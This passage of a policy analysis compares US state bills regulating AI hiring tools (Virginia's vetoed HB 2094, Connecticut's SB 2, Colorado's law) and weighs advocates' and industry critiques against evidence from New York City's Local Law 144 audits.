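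On either reading, Virginia's "substantial factor" could be narrower than the "controlling factor" that critics had opposed elsewhere. California committee staff had asked only whether a different output would have changed the decision. A ranking could meet that test even if a recruiter had considered it carefully, but Virginia's bill would not have covered the system in that case.

HB 2094 also limited high-risk systems to those "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or be a substantial factor in one, so the developer's purpose mattered, much as it did in Workday's draft. The bill excluded systems intended for "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision." A software company could have argued that sorting résumés before a recruiter reads them is such a task.

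### Would the Virginia bill have covered job applicants?

HB 2094 may not have protected people looking for work. It defined a consequential decision as one affecting a consumer's access to employment, among other things. But it defined a consumer as someone acting "only in an individual or household context" and excluded anyone acting in "a commercial or employment context." Applying for a job looks like acting in an employment context, and if it is, the definition of a consumer excluded job applicants from the bill's protection.

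Greenberg Traurig read the exclusion literally. A good argument against that reading is that it would leave the words "access to employment" with almost no effect. The bill also exempted AI acquired by federal agencies, except for systems used in employment and housing decisions, so legislators evidently expected the law to cover some hiring. They had probably taken the definition of a consumer from Virginia's 2021 privacy law, which uses the same wording and where excluding employees' data makes more sense. Connecticut's 2024 bill avoided the problem by defining a consumer as any resident of the state.

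For the systems it covered, HB 2094 required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to complete impact assessments. Following the bill's requirements gave a company a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The penalty was up to $1,000 for a violation and between $1,000 and $10,000 for a willful one, plus legal costs. California's AB 2930 had proposed far higher penalties for algorithmic discrimination. The attorney general could offer companies 45 days to fix a violation. A company that found a problem itself had a defense if it fixed the problem within 45 days, notified the attorney general and showed that it had mitigated any harm.

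### The veto and the link to Workday

The Virginia Senate had passed the bill 21 to 19. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. In his veto message he argued that the state would lose jobs and investment under the bill, that its rigid framework did not suit a fast-changing industry, and that small firms without large legal departments would struggle most to comply. He also said existing laws dealt with discrimination and misuse of data. The House sustained the veto on April 2, according to the bill history at Plural Policy (2025).

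HB 2094's connection to Workday is indirect. Maldonado sat on the steering committee of the working group to which Workday had presented its position in March 2024. The bill resembled Connecticut's and Colorado's in its impact assessments and separate duties for developers and deployers. Neither fact shows that Workday lobbied for HB 2094, endorsed it or wrote any of it.

The principal-basis definition resembles Workday's argument that the law should treat a tool differently when an informed person makes the final decision. But European data-protection law had singled out decisions based solely on automated processing years before Workday circulated its draft, and Virginia legislators could have drawn on that law or on many other sources.

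## Were the bills too weak, as consumer and civil-rights advocates said?

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 because he thought it would burden business, but consumer groups had opposed it because they thought companies could easily avoid it. *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), published by the privacy group EPIC the day after the veto, said the bill's shortcomings would have made it "almost meaningless in practice."

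Advocates had been saying much the same about other states' bills for a year. Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed Connecticut's SB 2 provision by provision in *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2* (2024), dated February 29. Two months later, Scherer and Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, made the argument in a Politico opinion article, *Are These States About to Make a Big Mistake on AI?* (2024).

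Gedye and Scherer counted closely related bills in at least ten states. They said the bills seemed at first to lay "a solid foundation" for transparency and bias testing, but that all of them had loopholes. They wanted laws to cover any AI program that could alter an important decision, and to require companies to explain their systems before a decision and explain any rejection afterward. They proposed that states either let people sue or give public agencies enough money, and the power to impose large enough fines, to make companies comply.

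### Which tools would the bills cover?

Scherer told The Record that the controlling-factor test "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law." In the Connecticut testimony, Scherer argued that vendors almost always describe their products as aids to human decisions, and employers always say that a person makes the final decision. A developer could therefore escape the bill by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and an employer could do so by having someone approve the software's recommendations without checking them. Civil-rights law, by contrast, generally applies whenever a forbidden factor influenced a decision, even if other factors mattered more. CDT wanted the bill to cover any system that "makes, or assists in making," a consequential decision.

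Workday answers that an informed person can use the software and still control the decision. Some recruiters surely do, but an employer may not be a good judge of whether its own recruiters do. In testimony on Connecticut's second SB 2, EPIC (2025) cited research by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot suggesting that AI influences people more than they realize. If so, a recruiter could sincerely claim to control a decision that the software's score had largely determined.

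CDT's wording has a drawback too, because almost any software a recruiter consults "assists" in some way. A law that broad could require assessments of tools that hardly matter. Bauer-Kahan had wanted to exclude such tools in California. The wording in the Politico article, software that "could alter the outcome," is a reasonable middle position.

### Fifty applications out of 500

Suppose 500 people apply for the retailer's warehouse job. The software scores all the applications, the recruiter reads the 50 with the highest scores, and nobody looks at the other 450.

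| Coverage test | The 450 unread applicants | The 50 whose applications the recruiter reads |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling factor, Workday's draft | Probably not covered if the developer sold the tool as an aid to recruiters | Probably not covered, for the same reason |
| Controlling factor, Connecticut's February 2024 definition of a high-risk system | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Substantial factor, Colorado's 2024 law | Covered | Probably covered |
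| Substantial factor, Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 | Probably covered | Uncertain |
| Principal basis, Virginia's HB 2094 | Uncertain | Probably not covered |

Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as the decision. If rejecting the 450 was a decision in itself, the score controlled it. If the only decision was whom to hire, the retailer could say that the recruiter made it. A higher score would have put the 51st applicant in front of the recruiter but might not have got that person the job.

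Virginia's test is the hardest to apply. Nobody considered the 450 applications, so the retailer appears to have relied on software without human review. But the retailer could reply that the recruiter took part in the hiring. On the narrower reading of the bill, any human involvement was enough to avoid coverage.

The retailer would have had other arguments. HB 2094 covered only systems "specifically intended" for such decisions, and Consumer Reports (2025) warned that developers could avoid the law by marketing their tools as "assisting." The bill also excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task," according to the text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)*. Connecticut's 2025 bill had the same exclusion, and EPIC pointed out that a company might call résumé screening such a task. Even if all these arguments failed, HB 2094's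 definition of a consumer might still have left out job applicants.

### Who checks the software, and who finds out about it?

The advocates also objected that companies would assess themselves. Scherer told The Record that an auditor is impartial, at least in theory, while a company reviewing its own product has a conflict of interest. According to CDT, vendors had already published misleading assessments. Some seemed to have picked favorable data, and others had hired outside reviewers but shown them only part of the data. CDT asked Connecticut to require an independent assessor with full access. It also wanted to stop employers from using a tool until they had dealt with any discrimination risk the assessment revealed.

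Labor unions had similar doubts. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation that opposed the state's bill, told Bedayn and colleagues that relying on companies to report on themselves would give them "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer." Workday replied that auditing had no agreed standards yet. The experience of New York City, which has required independent audits since 2023, gives that reply some support.

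Scherer thought the loopholes in the notice requirements were "the overarching No. 1 problem with all of these bills." If a company decides its tool is exempt, it does not have to disclose the tool, so nobody else knows there is anything to challenge. Gedye gave an example from housing in CDT's *Talking Tech with Grace Gedye and Matt Scherer On AI Governance*, a podcast recorded after Colorado passed its law in May 2024. Tenant-screening software had confused some applicants with people who had criminal records, and the applicants found out only because of consumer credit laws.

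Industry groups told Scherer that the disclosure requirements went too far and that legislators should wait for evidence of harm. Scherer replied that without disclosure the evidence would never appear. Companies also worried about lawsuits and trade secrets. CDT accepted that the law should protect trade secrets, but objected to a further exception for "confidential or proprietary information." The Connecticut bill did not define that phrase, so a company could apply it to almost anything.

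The last main objection was that only public officials could enforce the new duties. "Most people expect that if they're discriminated against in employment that they can sue," said Cody Venzke of the ACLU. They often can sue under older laws, as Mobley has done. A private right of action in the new bills would also have let them sue over a missing notice or a careless impact assessment.

Workday objected that judges are not technology experts. Sorelle Friedler, who studies AI bias at Haverford College, replied that suing is "generally how American society asserts our rights." Workday also pointed out that California's bill made the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department responsible for enforcement. Critics doubted that these offices had the staff or expertise to police AI in every workplace.

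*Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025), by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, cites a state fiscal analysis estimating that the bill would require two lawyers and an investigator, at $425,475 a year. Thierer expected the bureaucracy to grow. But under that estimate, three people would have had to oversee hiring, lending, housing and health-care software across the state, which is close to what the advocates feared.

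### Why EPIC opposed Virginia's bill and supported Connecticut's

On February 16, 2025, EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America asked Virginia's senators to vote against HB 2094 unless they amended it. Nine days later EPIC testified in favor of Connecticut's second SB 2, although it wanted many of the same changes there:

| Change requested in Virginia | Did EPIC also request it in Connecticut? |
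|---|---|
| Ban algorithmic discrimination outright | Yes |
| Remove the rebuttable presumptions | Yes |
| Close loopholes in "high-risk" and "substantial factor" | Yes |
| Let people appeal even if the company thinks an appeal is not in their interest | Yes |
| Give harmed people the right to sue | Yes |
| Stop excluding people who act in a commercial or employment context | No |
| Stop exempting entire organizations | No |
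| Limit what companies can withhold, even from the attorney general | No |

The last three requests probably explain much of why EPIC's verdict differed. They concerned people and organizations that Virginia's HB 2094 left out, and information that the only enforcer might never see. The principal-basis test narrowed the bill further. The bill included a right to appeal, but that right was of little use to people it did not cover.

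EPIC particularly liked Connecticut's disclosure rules. Developers and deployers would have had to describe their high-risk systems publicly and report discrimination to the attorney general if it had affected at least 1,000 people, a threshold EPIC wanted to remove. People subject to a decision would have received a notice, an explanation if the decision went against them and a chance to correct their data. The bill also guaranteed companies a chance to fix violations, but only for the first year, which EPIC considered a reasonable compromise.

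EPIC still thought Connecticut's coverage test was too narrow. The bill covered software output that "alters the outcome" of a decision, or that a company used as a basis for one. EPIC wanted it to say "in whole or in part," so that a company could not avoid the law by having a person approve the software's recommendation. EPIC had supported the committee's bill, not the much smaller one that the Senate later passed.

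### The sponsors' case

Some articles had accused Maroney and Capriglione, the Texas sponsor, of peddling "industry-written bills." Maroney rejected the charge, telling Bedayn and colleagues in April 2024 that industry was spending heavily to defeat the bills. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, had taken out advertisements and built a website against the legislation. "We've worked together with people from industry, from academia, from civil society," Maroney said.

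The sponsors also had a practical argument. Shelley Hughes, a Republican senator from Alaska who worked with the group, said legislators could adjust a law once they had passed it. Maldonado made a similar point after the Virginia veto. "I'm not intimidated, but we also have to be practical," she said in Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025).

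Some supporters of HB 2094 praised the features that advocates disliked. Renee Ding, who manages a fund supporting Democratic candidates, wrote in Cardinal News that the bill was narrow, covered systems that decide "with no human input" and had benefited from "thorough industry input." Another supporter, quoted in *Victory in Virginia*, welcomed a clause that let companies reuse assessments they had done under an equivalent law elsewhere, which would save paperwork. But CDT had opposed somewhat similar shortcuts in Connecticut, because a tool that is fair for one job at one employer may not be fair for another.

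### The opposite complaint

Business and free-market groups thought the bills did too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto HB 2094 on February 19, three days after the consumer groups' letter. It said legislators had not checked whether Virginia's existing laws already dealt with the problem. It also said the bill, unlike the state's privacy law, gave small businesses no explicit relief.

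Thierer called HB 2094 "unnecessary, burdensome" and too close to European regulation. He argued that discrimination was already illegal regardless of the tool used, and that only the largest companies could afford the paperwork. He also warned of a "highly politicized permitting process," which is misleading, because the bill did not require companies to get the state's permission before releasing a product. His complaint that "substantial factors" was too vague is fairer. Startups feared that the vague wording would cover them, while advocates feared that large companies would use it to avoid the bill's requirements.

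The two sides also agreed that the bills fit poorly with existing civil-rights law. The Chamber concluded that Virginia should try its existing laws first. CDT wanted Connecticut to build on its existing law, which includes a right to sue, and on its experienced human-rights commission.

With critics on both sides, only one of the seven bills had passed by late May 2024, according to *Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI’s hidden role* (Bedayn, 2024).

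These disagreements make it hard to say that "industry" wrote the bills. Workday and Microsoft supported California's AB 2930, while the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Scherer made the more precise claim on CDT's podcast that industry had a lot of input when legislators were drafting the Connecticut bill, and that labor and consumer groups had almost none. Industry groups then fought the Colorado bill that grew out of it. This could happen if a few companies wanted a moderate law that was the same everywhere and others wanted no law, or if a company helped with the first draft and disliked legislators' later changes. Scherer said that Colorado's sponsors had taken public-interest groups' comments seriously and improved the bill considerably, although he still thought it only borderline acceptable.

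Some of the weak wording may have come from the European Union's AI Act rather than from American companies. The R Street Institute traced the working group's bills to that act and to the Biden administration's AI policy. EPIC, which wanted stronger regulation, also thought the European act was the source of Connecticut's exception for "narrow procedural" tasks, one of the loopholes it most wanted to close.

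### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence on how rules like these work in practice. Since July 2023, employers that use certain hiring tools have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law covers a tool if its score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion people reached another way. It also applies to screening, so it would probably cover the tool that ruled out 450 of the retailer's applicants.

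*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested compliance in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the results and asked the employers for corrections. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report.

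These low figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used AI in hiring, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to people who had applied.

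The published audits also had problems. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and one used randomly generated scores in place of real applicants' results. Gerchick works at the ACLU, which had criticized Workday's model bill, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

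The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, though not as proof. For tools that score people, the city's rules define success as scoring above the median, which can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose the retailer's applicants are 250 men and 250 women, and 130 men and 120 women score above the median. The success rates are 52% and 48%, so the ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8. But the top 50 could consist of 35 men and 15 women. If only the top 50 counted as successes, the rates would be 14% and 6%, and the ratio would be 0.43.

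Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Worse results may have gone unpublished, since auditors told researchers in a companion study to *Null Compliance* that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a bad result could help someone sue the employer under other laws. The advocates wanted both more disclosure and more lawsuits, but the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to hide what they find.

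New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

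This evidence best supports the advocates' objection to the coverage tests. Like the "controlling factor" and "principal basis" tests, New York's applies mainly to tools that dominate a decision and lets employers decide whether their own tools are covered. The evidence is less relevant to Colorado's broader test. New York's experience also supports the worry about relying on a public agency, although the city's department depended on complaints and could not demand information, and state attorneys general usually have more power. Individuals could not sue under the city's law, so its record is not evidence of whether private lawsuits would have worked better.

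The evidence on independent audits is mixed. New York City's Local Law 144 required them, but many were uninformative, which is consistent with Workday's warning about immature standards. However, the law regulated only employers, which often cannot see how a vendor's software works. The state bills would also have required developers to supply information, which might have made audits more useful. Neither group of researchers could tell whether Local Law 144 had reduced discrimination in hiring.
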